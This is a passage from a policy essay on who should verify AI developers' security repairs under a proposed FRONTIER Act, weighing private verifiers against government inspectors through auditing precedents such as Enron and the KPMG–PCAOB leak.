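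Verifiers also accumulate secrets. A verifier with three clients would hold a list of unrepaired weaknesses at three highly valuable targets, and the bill requires it to keep its reports and supporting material for at least five years. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports as well, and the text does not make clear whether their copies would always be redacted. A developer may restrict its annual auditor to protect cybersecurity, but it may restrict a verifier only to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Congress should allow restrictions on verifiers for cybersecurity too, and verifiers should leave the evidence on the developer's premises wherever they can.

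Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. A developer that only just qualifies as very large has spent an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI, so a $5 million annual assessment would add about 0.15 percent. At the lower threshold, where a developer has spent about $333 million a year, a $1 million audit would add 0.3 percent. The larger burden is likely to be on the few engineers who can answer the assessors' questions, who are often the ones who should be making the repairs.

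### Government inspectors or private ones

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would choose its own verifier, which the history of auditing suggests is risky. Until 2002, big American audit firms reviewed each other's quality controls. In January 2002, a few weeks after Enron's collapse, Deloitte published a favourable review of Arthur Andersen, the firm that had audited Enron. Congress replaced these peer reviews with PCAOB inspections for auditors of public companies.

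Unlike auditors hired by the developer, government inspectors don't depend on it for future work. The government can give them classified intelligence about which attackers are targeting AI companies and how, and they can spot faults that recur across developers. With a suitable statute, they could enter a data centre without the developer's permission, and a developer that refused them entry would be breaking the law rather than a contract.

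But Davis-Besse shows that public inspectors can be too lenient, and they can also be compromised. In 2015, a PCAOB inspector left to join the audit firm KPMG and took confidential information about which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Others at the PCAOB later leaked more, and KPMG used it to improve its inspection results. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Advance knowledge of inspections would be just as useful to an AI developer. AI companies also pay far more than the government does, so inspectors would have a financial reason to join the companies they inspect. After the disputes of 2026, developers may also fear that an administration would use inspections to punish them for something unrelated.

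The strongest arrangement would probably have private verifiers do most of the retesting and a small government team retest a random sample of closed findings without warning. Suppose a verifier has closed 50 findings in a year, and five of the repairs don't work. If government inspectors retest ten of the 50, they have about a 69 percent chance of finding at least one of the five. A verifier that could lose its licence over such a discovery would have a good reason to try the removed accounts itself before closing the finding.
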